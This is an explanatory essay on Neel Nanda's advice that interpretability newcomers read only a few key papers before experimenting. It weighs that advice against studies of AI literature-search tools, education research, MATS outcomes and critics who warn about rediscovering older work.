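# Neel Nanda's advice to read briefly before running interpretability experiments

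## What the advice says and who it is for

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He also supervises newcomers through MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, and has worked with about 60 of them, according to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*. Since 2022 he has published guides for people who want to enter the field, many of whom start alone and without a supervisor. He advises them to learn the basics fast, read a few key papers, begin running experiments early and build a deep knowledge of the literature later. This reverses a common academic order, in which a student completes a literature review before starting a project.

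Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how AI models work by examining their internals. Nanda acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition, and builds his own from the two words. Interpretability means understanding how a model behaves and why, and mechanistic means using the model's weights and activations to do so. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and the activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes an input. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, Nanda pointed out that researchers can see all of these numbers but don't know what they mean. His definition is deliberately broad and includes any use of the internals that leads to understanding. Much earlier work aimed to reverse-engineer models completely, which he now considers close to hopeless. Studying a model only through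 its inputs and outputs falls outside his definition, though he recommends that too when it answers the question.

### A beginner's experiment

One of the exercises Nanda sets for beginners gives an idea of how small an experiment in this field can be. The learner asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then runs them through a second model such as GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and is small enough for free online computing services. At a middle layer the learner records the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. If h(x) stands for the average activation on prompt x, the learner computes the difference between the two means:

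v = (1/32) Σ h(happy prompt) − (1/32) Σ h(sad prompt)

The result is a "steering vector". The learner adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while GPT-2 Small responds to other prompts, so that h becomes h + αv, then asks a language model to rate how happy the responses seem. The ratings should go up. Nanda advises leaving out the first token of each prompt, because its activations are abnormal, and trying many values of α, because the model's behaviour depends heavily on it.

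The exercise involves no training and very little reading. Nanda does not say how long it takes, but in 2022 he wrote that anyone with the basics should be able to run simple experiments on small models within minutes. He calls the path from an idea to its result a feedback loop, and short loops are a large part of why he thinks people can learn this field on their own. The exercise teaches people how to handle activations, but it is a borderline case of interpretability by his own definition, since he classes steering a model's behaviour as a use of its internals rather than a way of understanding it.

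### Four phases of research and three stages of learning

In April 2025 Nanda published *How I Think About My Research Process*, which he wrote for an interpretability audience and hoped would suit any empirical science with short feedback loops. There he divides a research project into four phases:

- **Ideation:** the researcher chooses a problem or an area to work on.
- **Exploration:** the researcher runs experiments to find out which questions to ask. The aim is to gain information, and a clear plan is unnecessary.
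- **Understanding:** the researcher has a specific hypothesis and looks for evidence for and against it.
- **Distillation:** the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, assembles evidence that would persuade a sceptic, and writes them up.

In the exploration phase, a researcher might have only a broad question, such as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. The understanding phase begins once the researcher has a testable hypothesis, for instance that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that closes the user's turn. Nanda expects people to slip back into earlier phases, and he thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis when they are still exploring.

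The phases describe a project. For the person learning to carry one out, Nanda set a separate timetable in his September 2025 guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*:

| Stage of learning | Length | Main work | Place of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics | At most one month of full-time work, about 200 hours | Coding a transformer (the design behind current language models), learning the core techniques and the software | Skim widely; read at least one paper carefully and in full |
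| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks in all, one to five days per project | Throwaway projects that practise exploration and understanding | Stop to learn background when a project calls for it, for half a day if necessary |
| Towards full projects | Sprints of one to two weeks, with no fixed end | More ambitious projects that add ideation and distillation | Build up knowledge of the literature throughout |

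Nanda treats the month as a maximum, though he lets part-time learners take longer and tells people with a head start to move on sooner. The 200 hours have to cover linear algebra, programming and practice with each technique as well as reading papers. He is less definite about when to move on from mini-projects. He suggests two to four weeks in one place and three to four in another, and he expects the change to be gradual. At the end of each sprint, the researcher decides whether to continue, and Nanda's default is to change direction unless the project looks really promising.

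Mini-projects need little knowledge of the literature because the learner can borrow the idea. Nanda suggests replicating a key result from a known paper and then extending it, for example by trying the same method on another model. He estimates that learning to come up with good research ideas involves waiting months for feedback, so he tells beginners to "cheat" and take well-defined ones from elsewhere. He leaves ideation and distillation until the third stage, since those are the phases in which a researcher has to explain what is new about a project.

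The advice is for people who are new to interpretability but not necessarily new to research. Nanda assumes basic Python and introductory machine learning. He expects researchers from other subjects to go through the same stages, because some of their instincts will need relearning, but to do so faster. The people he has supervised range from undergraduates to professors, and in one 2025 MATS cohort five of his eight scholars had started with minimal experience of interpretability. He notes that most industry labs demand much stronger engineering skills, so he does not claim that the curriculum prepares people for every job in the field.

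### The wording, and how it changed

Nanda's most direct statement about how much to read is in the discussion of ideation in *How I Think About My Research Process*. He tells researchers to understand how their work fits into the existing literature, including what is already known about the problem and what remains open. But he says people on their first project or two should, where possible, rely on a mentor for guidance and "just read a few key papers", because deep knowledge of a literature takes time and is easier to build after some hands-on experience. For literature reviews in unfamiliar areas, he recommends Google's and OpenAI's "Deep Research" tools, which search and summarise sources automatically.

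He puts no number on "a few". Short paraphrases of the concession tend to omit that it covers a first project or two and assumes, where possible, a mentor who already knows the literature. In the September guide, Nanda says a good mentor points newcomers to relevant papers, so a beginner with a mentor can read little and rely on the mentor's reading. For people without a mentor, he suggests replicating and extending an existing paper, which at least gives them a starting point in the literature.

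By September 2025, Nanda was warning that "academic types" often spend months reading every paper they can find before writing any code. He tells them to mix reading with coding tutorials or small explorations from the start, and to read more when a project exposes a gap in their knowledge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded that July, he had made the same complaint about people who feel they must read "at least 20 papers" before doing anything. He gave that number as an example of the mistake, not as a recommended limit.

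Nanda's first guide of this kind, from December 2022, left more room for reading. He asked learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with model internals. After the fundamentals, they could explore and build on one paper, work on a concrete open problem, or "read around the field", by which he meant doing a literature review. He let them pick whichever appealed to them and told those with no preference to start with the single paper. For the literature review, he wanted people to write code as they read and to understand a few important papers deeply rather than skim many. He suggested finishing with a talk or a notebook that replicated some of the claims.

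Nanda's 2025 timetable has no separate stage for a literature review. In 2022 he set a minimum share of time for code, but he now sets a maximum length for the whole preparatory stage. The new rule is stricter for anyone inclined to keep reading, because a person could follow the 2022 proportion for a year without starting a project. He also now wants newcomers to skim most papers with the help of a language model and put real effort into a handful. This may be partly because the field has grown, since in 2022 he said there were "not that many" papers. His underlying view changed much less. In 2022 he already saw no sharp boundary between reading and doing research, and he wanted people to test a paper's basic claims on the model it studied.

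A reader of the 2022 guide asked how long each of the fundamental steps should take. Nanda replied with rough guesses: 10 to 40 hours for the machine learning prerequisites, 10 to 20 for implementing a transformer, 10 to 20 for the software, and 5 to 20 for learning about the field. The total is 35 to 100 hours, of which learning about the field takes up a fifth or less. He said he was extremely uncertain about the figures and kept them out of the guide because he did not want people to feel bad if they took longer. The 5 to 20 hours were for an optional step, reading through an explainer of the field's main concepts until most of it made rough sense.

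Nanda still thinks researchers need to know the literature. In 2025 he listed this knowledge among the main requirements of the third stage, along with scepticism, prioritisation and productivity, and he described how it helps in every phase of research. Researchers draw on it for ideas during ideation and for techniques during exploration. When they test a hypothesis, earlier papers suggest rival explanations and the standard of proof to meet, and when they write up a result, they have to place it among existing work. He told people not to worry if this knowledge grows slowly, as long as it keeps growing.

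### Learning a field and checking a project

Nanda treats two kinds of literature review differently. The first is learning a field's concepts and methods and getting some sense of what people have tried. This has no natural end, because a person can always justify reading another paper. The second is checking whether somebody has already done a particular project, a narrow, answerable question that comes up again with every new project. A beginner with a well-aimed search may find in an afternoon the one paper that matters, even if someone who has read fifty others has missed it.

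Nearly all of Nanda's warnings about too much reading concern learning the field, but he tells researchers working towards full projects to look for earlier work before they begin. For mini-projects, he says learners should not worry about novelty because the purpose is to learn, and deliberate replication is one of his standard suggestions. One reader asked him how a beginner who had found no earlier work on a question in a literature review could tell whether it was worth exploring or merely obvious. Nanda answered that this depends on research taste, the judgement about problems and results that comes with experience, and that people starting out should not care about it yet.

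Nanda's own limits are therefore a month for the basics, a few key papers for a first project or two, and, much more tentatively, 5 to 20 hours for an overview of the field. He has also limited time on research itself. For the MATS applications due in August 2025, he asked candidates to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more for a summary. General learning beforehand did not count toward the limit.

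Nanda's 2022 and 2025 guides set no number of hours for the search that precedes a project. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) allots five weeks to an online exploration phase for about 32 people and 12 weeks to a research phase for about eight, but it doesn't divide up the time within either phase. The newest of Nanda's posts listed with *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* in late October 2026 were research results and a hiring notice, so a reader who wants a time limit for the search has to set one without a figure from him.

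## How to do the first reading within a time limit

Nanda's guides contain most of a method for a short first reading, though he never sets it out as a sequence. In order, the steps are:

1. Write the question in one sentence. This step is an inference from his advice.
2. Ask an AI search tool for the closest earlier work, the standard baselines and the known pitfalls. Nanda recommends the tools, and the division into three requests is an inference.
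3. Confirm that the papers exist and support what the tool claims about them. Nanda suggests several checks but treats them as optional.
4. Skim most of the papers and read one to three closely. This is Nanda's rule, apart from the exact number.
5. Stop at the limit and list the papers still unread. This is an inference too.

### The question and the search

The sentence that states the research question should name the model, the method and the behaviour under study, because those are the terms to search for. A learner who is still exploring can describe a puzzling behaviour instead. A question that takes a paragraph to state is probably too big for a project of a few days.

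The three requests cover what a mentor would otherwise supply, including the standard baselines, the simple existing methods that a new one has to beat. For example, anyone who proposes a steering vector has to show that it works better than changing the model's written instructions. Nanda also wants researchers to know the "gotchas", the known ways a type of experiment can mislead. A learner without a mentor can ask a search tool for all of this, and Nanda suggests giving the tool a survey or a paper to start from.

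Nanda uses surveys and annotated reading lists as guides to the field. He recommends the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). He is one of its authors, and he warns readers not to defer to it too much because the contributors disagree with each other and often hold strong views. His own list of favourite papers, from mid-2024, has a note on each paper and puts the most important ones in bold. He tells newcomers to read all the notes, mark what interests them and go deeper only there. Such guides go out of date, and Nanda later wrote that his list badly needed an update. They can also direct readers to papers that contain mistakes. One reader objected that a mathematical claim in a paper at the top of the list was wrong, and Nanda agreed to add a caveat, though he still recommended the paper for its way of thinking about transformers.

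In September 2025, Nanda named Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking for the search, and predicted that this part of his guide would quickly go out of date. Newer models have since replaced all three. Tests of their successors suggest that search tools usually find something relevant but miss much of the relevant work.

For *Inspire*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 476 recent computer science papers as open research problems, with the solutions removed, and asked AI agents to find the earlier work each project had drawn on. The agents could search only literature from at least three months before the paper came out, and could submit ten answers. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, found 21.5% of the relevant papers on average. It found at least one for 72.3% of the problems, but three or more for only 32.1% of those that had at least three to find. The largest loss came at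 the search stage, where many relevant papers never appeared in the results. Someone repeating a known experiment has an easier task, because the original paper gives them terms to search for.

Even a search for an exact phrase can miss many papers. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, and compared the results with 102 articles from an earlier manual review. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. With a university library login, the best tool's total rose to 82, so paywalls accounted for much of the gap. Paywalls matter less in interpretability, where most papers are free to read. But some researchers in the field publish on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a search limited to academic databases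 will miss those posts.

It makes sense to run the search two or three times, in different words and with more than one tool, because an empty result is weak evidence that nobody has done the work.

### Checking what the tool reports

Nanda suggests asking the model to support its answers with quotations, then checking that the quotations are real. Another check is to give the answer to a second model and ask for harsh criticism. He words such requests as if someone else had written the text, because models tend to flatter the person they are talking to. He also asks several models the same question and trusts the points they agree on. He admits he often skips these checks because he considers the best reasoning models "pretty good now".

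The evidence mostly supports Nanda on invented papers, provided that the learner uses a leading model. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven deep research tools to find the studies behind a table in a review of heart-muscle proteins, and ran each tool five times. Five tools invented no references, but Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2 invented 45% and 29% of theirs. The most complete tool, based on Claude Opus 4.8, found 53.7% of the 19 known references on average. Its single runs ranged from 37% to 74%, which is another reason to search more than once. The learner can check that each paper exists by opening its page, which takes a minute.

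Wrong descriptions of real papers are more common and harder to spot. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, hid those papers from the search, and asked six AI systems whether anyone had studied the questions. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but plainly said they were unstudied in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Most of the ordinary answers acknowledged that the question was open but said related work had already done most of what it asked for. Of 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered the question, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

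A beginner who trusts the ordinary answer could therefore drop a project that nobody has done. All six systems showed the same tendency, so comparing several models, as Nanda advises, would not reliably expose it. When an earlier paper had answered a question and the systems were given that paper, their answers stated this plainly in 88% to 100% of cases. A vague statement that a topic is "substantially studied" deserves much less trust than a plain statement that a named paper has answered the question.

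The remedy that worked for Zyskind is easy to copy. The learner asks for a yes-or-no judgement in a fresh conversation, then gives the model the full text of the closest paper and asks which parts of the question the paper leaves unanswered. It is best to give the model one paper at a time. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source deep research systems. When a system summarised or quoted a single document, about 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences had faults. When one of the systems summarised all the results of a search together, 62% did. The comparison is rough because the faults include missing citations as well as invented content, and the systems used different models.

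### Little effort on most papers, much on a few

Nanda recommends what he calls a "barbell" strategy for reading, which means spending minimal effort on most papers and a lot on a few, with little in between. For most papers, the learner reads the abstract or an AI summary, asks the AI a question or two and moves on. Nanda doesn't think people need to open every paper a search brings up, because even summaries give them some awareness of what others have tried.

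Close reading is much slower. Nanda expects the reader to write a summary and to be able to explain why the paper exists, what problem it addresses and how it relates to other work. An AI model can answer questions, but the reader still has to read the paper. As practice, he suggests stopping after the introduction to predict the methods and main results, then comparing the predictions with the rest of the paper.

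For a mini-project, the paper to read closely is nearly always the one the learner plans to replicate. If time remains, a paper that criticises it is a better second choice than another paper like it. Nanda thinks many papers are misleading or false, and he is sure that at least one he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. Close reading should produce details to use in the experiment, such as a published number to reproduce, the baseline and the conditions under which the method fails.

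### When to stop and when to go back

The reader stops when the time runs out, even if the reading feels incomplete. Nanda warns that people shouldn't expect to feel "done" even after a month on the basics, so that feeling is a poor guide to when to end an afternoon's search. The list of unread papers makes stopping easier. Each entry needs only a title and a few words on why the paper might be relevant, such as "may explain failures on long prompts".

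Letting the AI tool run for longer is a poor way around the time limit. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) raised the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make for each report from 2 to 150. The share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An AI judge checked the claims and counted unclear cases as unsupported, which may exaggerate the number of failures but not obviously the decline.

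After that, it makes sense to read again when the researcher is stuck, gets an odd result, has a hypothesis worth testing, or is writing up the work. An odd result may be a known artefact, like the abnormal activations on the first token of a prompt, and readers of the write-up will ask how the result compares with the standard baselines. Nanda recommends using AI search tools regularly throughout a project. One can infer from his advice that deciding to continue after a sprint is another reason to search, because a search takes a few hours and the next sprint takes one or two weeks.

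### An illustration: 40 hours on truth probes

One of Nanda's suggested mini-projects is to repeat the truth probes from "The Geometry of Truth", by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, on a newer model, then try to break them. The hours and details below are illustrative and do not come from him. Forty hours is five working days, the top of his range for a mini-project.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. Here the information is whether a statement is true. If h(x) stands for the activations at one layer after the model reads statement x, a common form of the probe is:

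p(true) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Marks and Tegmark found this kind of linear structure across model families, with a direction that carried over from one subject to another.

A learner might ask whether a linear probe trained on plain true and false statements still works when a user makes the same claims in a conversation. A good first search would turn up the main pitfall, negation. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that a model represents truth in two dimensions rather than one. The failure also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes that were almost perfect on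 simple statements from layer 4 onwards got the negated versions backwards in layers 4 to 10, but worked on them in the middle layers. A learner who didn't know this could mistake a published effect for a bug or a discovery.

| Hours | Work | What it should produce | Signs that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | First search and reading: 15 minutes on the question, 45 on searching and checking, 2 hours on reading | One page with the question, a published result to reproduce, a baseline, the known pitfalls and the unread papers | The page gives no result to aim for, or doesn't mention negation |
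| 9 | Replication on the newer model | A plot of the probe's accuracy at each layer, on subjects absent from its training data, beside the baseline | Accuracy stays near 50% at every layer, or stays high after the learner shuffles the training labels |
| 22 | Extension to conversations | Accuracy on the new examples, a random sample of successes and failures, and a test of at least one rival explanation | Two hours pass and the learner has found out nothing new, or the probe fails on plain statements as soon as they are in chat format |
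| 5 | Second search and reading | A sentence on each of the two or three nearest papers, with what it tested and left open, and a corrected statement of the result | The reading drifts back to truth probes in general, or a rival explanation turns up too late to test |
| 1 | Review | A list of mistakes and of what to do differently next time | The list covers the results but none of the learner's decisions |

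A natural baseline is to ask the model directly whether each statement is true. If that works as well as the probe, the probe has no practical advantage as a detector, though it may still reveal something about the model's internals. The 50% figure assumes equal numbers of true and false statements.

The extension gets the most time because the learner has to build a new dataset and find out what the probe is detecting, which might be a user's confident tone or familiar wording. Chat formatting is also likely to cause trouble. Nanda warns that each family of open models has its own format and that using the wrong one can corrupt results without any obvious sign.

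The second search can start before hour 34. It is more useful once the extension has produced a specific result, while there is still time to test another explanation. If the replication overruns, the learner should shorten the extension and keep the review, for which Nanda recommends at least an hour after every mini-project. During the review, the learner should also look again at the list of unread papers. If one of them would have saved a day of work, the next project may need a longer first search.

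## Why experiment before reading widely

The 40-hour plan sets aside about a fifth of its time for searching and reading, mostly after the first results. Nanda favours this kind of balance because he thinks beginners learn fastest from quick feedback and a project shows them what to read. He also thinks many papers are unreliable, and that older ones can draw newcomers into work the field has moved on from. Some of these reasons support careful reading as much as they support early experiments.

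### Quick feedback

Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly a learner finds out whether a choice was right, and tells people to start with the skills that give the fastest feedback.

| Time to feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
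| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to change direction; recognising a bad idea before spending a project on it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

A researcher whose experiments take half an hour can see up to 400 results in a 200-hour month. One who works in two-week sprints sees two, and one who needs several months to learn whether an idea was good sees none. Nanda argues that researchers start out confused and each result changes what they should try next, so running everything at once doesn't make up for slow feedback. He therefore tells them to test code on a small model first and to do quick, crude experiments before slow, conclusive ones. While exploring, he aims for a new plot every few minutes.

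This is a good argument for writing code early, but it is less useful for deciding how much to read. Nanda counts deep knowledge of the literature among the slower skills to learn, yet a reader can get quick feedback on a single paper by summarising it to a language model and asking for criticism, as he recommends. Quick feedback can also mislead, since a plot immediately shows that the code ran, but a probe can score well for the wrong reason. Nanda considers the ability to spot such illusions slow to learn, and a beginner can find out from earlier papers which ones to check for.

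### What a project shows the reader

Nanda's second reason is that having a project helps researchers know what to look for when they read. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Someone who reads about the technique has little reason to remember how it fails until their own experiment produces nonsense and they need to look up why.

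Nanda's short project on Othello-GPT began this way, from one paper. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a small language model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A non-linear probe could still recover from the model's activations which squares held black or white pieces, but a linear probe did much worse. This gap surprised Nanda because researchers in the field generally expected models to represent such information linearly.

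In March 2023 he published an explanation. The model predicts moves for both players, and it keeps track of whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Let m be +1 for a piece belonging to that player and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the piece is then:

c = m × s

A linear probe adds up weighted activations and can't multiply two of them together, so it fails to recover c even when m is easy to read. Nanda trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "theirs" and "empty", and they worked. He then changed the activations along a probe's direction, as if a piece had changed sides, and the model's predicted moves became the legal ones for the altered board.

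The project shows how much a researcher can learn from one paper and a trained model that its authors shared. It is weak evidence about beginners, though. Nanda had published his first guide to the field three months earlier, and he could see that the linear probes' failure was odd only because he knew what researchers expected of them. A newcomer could have accepted the paper's result.

The argument from context therefore supports alternating between reading and experiments more than it supports a short review at the start. It is also incomplete, because learners only notice gaps in their knowledge that cause visible problems. For example, using the wrong chat format can corrupt results without any obvious sign. Learners need to search briefly for known pitfalls before the experiment, because the results may give them no reason to search afterward.

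### Unreliable papers and unreliable experiments

Nanda estimates, from personal impression rather than a count, that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation for its results that nobody tested. He gives a good example in the original paper on RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The paper claimed that the method relied on a meaningful steering vector, but follow-up work found that it relied on adding a vector so large that it broke the model, and that a random vector did just as well.

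If Nanda is right, someone who picks one paper at random has a one-in-two chance of reading only useless work, compared with one in eight for someone who picks three, so a short reading list has to be well chosen. Beginners also need the literature to find out which papers have failed, since someone who read only the original RMU paper would probably have believed it.

Practice improves a learner's judgement. Nanda suggests looking for flaws in published papers and, ideally, rerunning their experiments. This seems right, because a learner who has seen a random vector work as well as their own steering vector will look for that comparison in other people's work.

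The same doubts apply to whatever the learner finds. Nanda treats every result as false until he has good evidence for it, and exciting results as especially suspect, because few true results are exciting and a fair number of false ones are. His reasoning follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(true | exciting) = P(exciting | true) P(true) / [P(exciting | true) P(true) + P(exciting | false) P(false)]

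Suppose that half of all results are true, and that 5% of true results and 20% of false ones look exciting. An exciting result then has a 20% chance of being true. If only a quarter of a beginner's results are true, the chance falls to about 8%. Nanda advises spending five minutes listing the ways a hypothesis could be false before testing it, but someone who has read very little will think of fewer.

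### Work the field has left

Newcomers who catch up by reading older papers may not realise that researchers have moved on. In September 2025 Nanda named three examples:

- **Toy models:** researchers trained small models on tasks such as arithmetic and worked out how they solved them. Nanda did this himself, and no longer recommends it because he doubts that further insights will carry over to real models.
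- **Circuits:** researchers traced which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. He still wants people to learn the techniques, but thinks that finding another circuit is no longer enough for a new contribution.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** these are networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few units, which researchers hope are easier to interpret. He objects to papers that make small refinements to the method or apply it without a good reason, and still considers it a useful tool.

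Nanda's own priorities have changed quickly. MATS dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, the same period as his list of favourite papers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described how his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on tasks where it could test whether interpretability was useful for safety.

The remedy is to read recent work first or ask someone who knows the field. Experimenting early doesn't prevent the problem, because a beginner who replicates one old paper can have the same problem as a beginner who reads twenty. Nanda places this warning after the mini-projects, when he thinks novelty begins to matter, so it has little bearing on a first project.

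A method's age is a poor guide to whether it is still worth using. Linear probes are about a decade old and among the field's simplest tools, but Nanda considers them a highly competitive way to monitor AI systems cheaply, for instance to catch users trying to make biological weapons. He finds it "kind of embarrassing" that such an old technique seems to be the very helpful one. He also says this kind of work must be evaluated carefully and compared with strong baselines, so a beginner who takes up the old method still has to know what others have done with it recently. Nanda offers his list of fads as nudges and accepts that he may be wrong about some of them.

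### Evidence from teaching

Education researchers have studied the related question of whether students learn more by attempting a problem before or after the lesson. In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51) on tests of conceptual understanding and of applying it to new problems. That would place the average problem-first student at about the 64th percentile of the other group. The two groups did about equally well on tests of carrying out a procedure.

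The benefit was larger when teachers closely followed "productive failure", a method Kapur developed. Students work on a problem before learning the concepts it requires, make several attempts, which usually fail, and then have a lesson that builds on those attempts. Sinha and Kapur also gave an estimate of 0.87 after adjusting for publication bias, but the adjustment method uses only statistically significant comparisons, so 0.36 is the safer figure. They found their studies by searching for articles that cited Kapur's work, so they may have missed research from other traditions.

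The exceptions were children in the second to fifth grades and students learning general skills, such as how to change one variable at a time in an experiment. Both groups did slightly better with the lesson first. One explanation is that students practising a general skill can't easily tell from the problem what counts as a failure. The exception for general skills is a difficulty for Nanda's case, because designing sound experiments is much of what he wants beginners to learn.

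Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argued more broadly against leaving beginners to discover things for themselves. People can hold perhaps four to seven new items in working memory and actively process perhaps two or three. These limits disappear for material they already know well. Expert chess players, for instance, remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but have no such advantage with random arrangements of pieces. A beginner searching for a solution uses up the working memory needed for learning, and can search for a long time without learning much. Kirschner and colleagues also reject the idea that students should learn a science by imitating how researchers practise it, since researchers already have the knowledge that guides their search.

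The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Both groups in Sinha and Kapur's comparisons eventually got the lesson, so the results are about when to teach it and don't support skipping it. Kirschner and colleagues object to too little guidance, and accept that guidance matters less as learners gain knowledge. Nanda's first month includes plenty of guidance: coding tutorials with set exercises, explanations of the main techniques, and a language model as a tutor. Learners who replicate a paper can also check their work against a published result. The objection to minimal guidance applies most strongly to open-ended exploration by a beginner working alone.

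More recent work fits the sequence of learning the basics first and practicing soon after. *After initial acquisition, problem-solving leads to better long-term* (2025) compared students who solved practice problems with students who studied worked examples, once both had learned the basics. The groups did not differ significantly after five minutes, but the problem-solvers did better after a week, so an immediate test can miss the benefit of practice.

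At university level, *Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) followed four yearly cohorts who could attempt optional problems before lectures. Their exam results were 0.28 to 0.59 standard deviations above those of earlier cohorts. The study had no control group and students chose whether to take part, so the improvement may have had other causes.

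The lessons in these studies differed from research training. Nearly three-quarters of Sinha and Kapur's comparisons came from mathematics and physics, and many of the lessons took only a few hours. The teacher knew the answer and could explain where the students had gone wrong. A person starting an interpretability project alone may have nobody to explain their mistakes, and the answer may not be known yet. The teaching research gives reasonable support to trying a problem before studying it in depth, provided that good explanations follow, but it doesn't show how many papers to read first.

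### Evidence from MATS

Nanda considers the application task for his MATS stream, which has a 20-hour limit, a fairly realistic simulation of research, and he says the results often surprise the applicants themselves. He reported that the five scholars who had joined his eighth cohort with minimal interpretability experience were doing very well, and that all his recent scholars had published a paper at a leading machine learning conference.

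The record shows that some newcomers can do publishable research within months, but not that they succeeded because they read less. Applicants with little experience of interpretability may still have read widely, and the time limit doesn't count any reading they did beforehand. Nanda also gives them a file of about 600,000 tokens, roughly the length of several books, to load into a language model. It contains key papers, tutorials and software documentation, so applicants can draw on a lot of literature they haven't read.

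Selection is another difficulty. About a quarter of the people who get through the application reach the research phase, and Nanda chooses them mainly on how well they do in a two-week sprint. They are likely to be unusually good at learning through experiments, so what works for them may not suit everyone else.

They also have a lot of help, so a beginner who copies the short reading but works alone is following a different method. Nanda meets each pair of scholars for an hour and a half a week, suggests papers they may have missed, and looks for flaws in their results. For the whole summer 2026 programme, MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with at least an hour of mentoring a week. Most fellows also meet weekly with research managers, who help them plan their work and get past obstacles.

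A randomised trial within the programme could separate these effects. In the autumn 2025 round, candidates had three part-time weeks to prepare for the sprint, which they could divide as they liked between reading, mini-projects and talks. Nanda could randomly assign half of them to spend those weeks mainly reading and half mainly on mini-projects, then ask someone who didn't know the assignments to judge the sprints. Because candidates work in pairs, one cohort would give only about eight sprints per group, enough to detect a very large difference but not a modest one.

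## How early experiments repeat known work

A trial like that could show whether reading or practice leads to better sprints, but the main objection to a short first reading is that even a well-run sprint can repeat a result published years ago. Newcomers search with the terms they know, which come only from the few key papers they have read, so they are likely to miss an older result that goes by a different name. They may then spend weeks repeating it, leave out a comparison that specialists consider standard, or announce a discovery that others have already explained away.

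In the late 2010s, many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings (lists of numbers not shaped by training) than from a trained model. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe in *Mechanistic?* how researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. A beginner who knows only recent papers can train a probe, see 90% accuracy and not think to try it on an untrained model.

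### The critics

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the problem to two research communities that developed separately. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying how language models work internally since about 2016 and had a workshop on it, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began in 2020 with image models and moved to language in 2021. Many of its researchers came from outside NLP, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed.

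When the two groups met, the NLP researchers complained on social media. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion wrote that one prominent paper had failed to engage with about five years of work on its topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe noticed that popular guides to the field, including Nanda's, often start the history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Someone who takes a few key papers from such a guide is unlikely to learn about earlier work.

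Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, had already criticised the advice in *EIS V* (2023), a post in his Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He had often heard people in the AI safety community tell junior researchers to read little and dive into projects. He agreed that nothing replaces project experience, but warned that ignoring outside work leads to "reinventing, renaming, and repeating" it. He didn't say who gave the advice, and he thanked Nanda, among others, for comments on the post.

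Casper's best example is about vocabulary. Mechanistic interpretability researchers call a neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things, and explain this by "superposition", the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. He pointed out that others had been studying "entanglement" since 2012, and that a 2016 paper had already used "polysemous" and "superposition" for words with several meanings. A related idea from 1989 was called "distributed coding". These ideas are not all the same, though, because research on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as there are dimensions, while superposition involves more features than dimensions.

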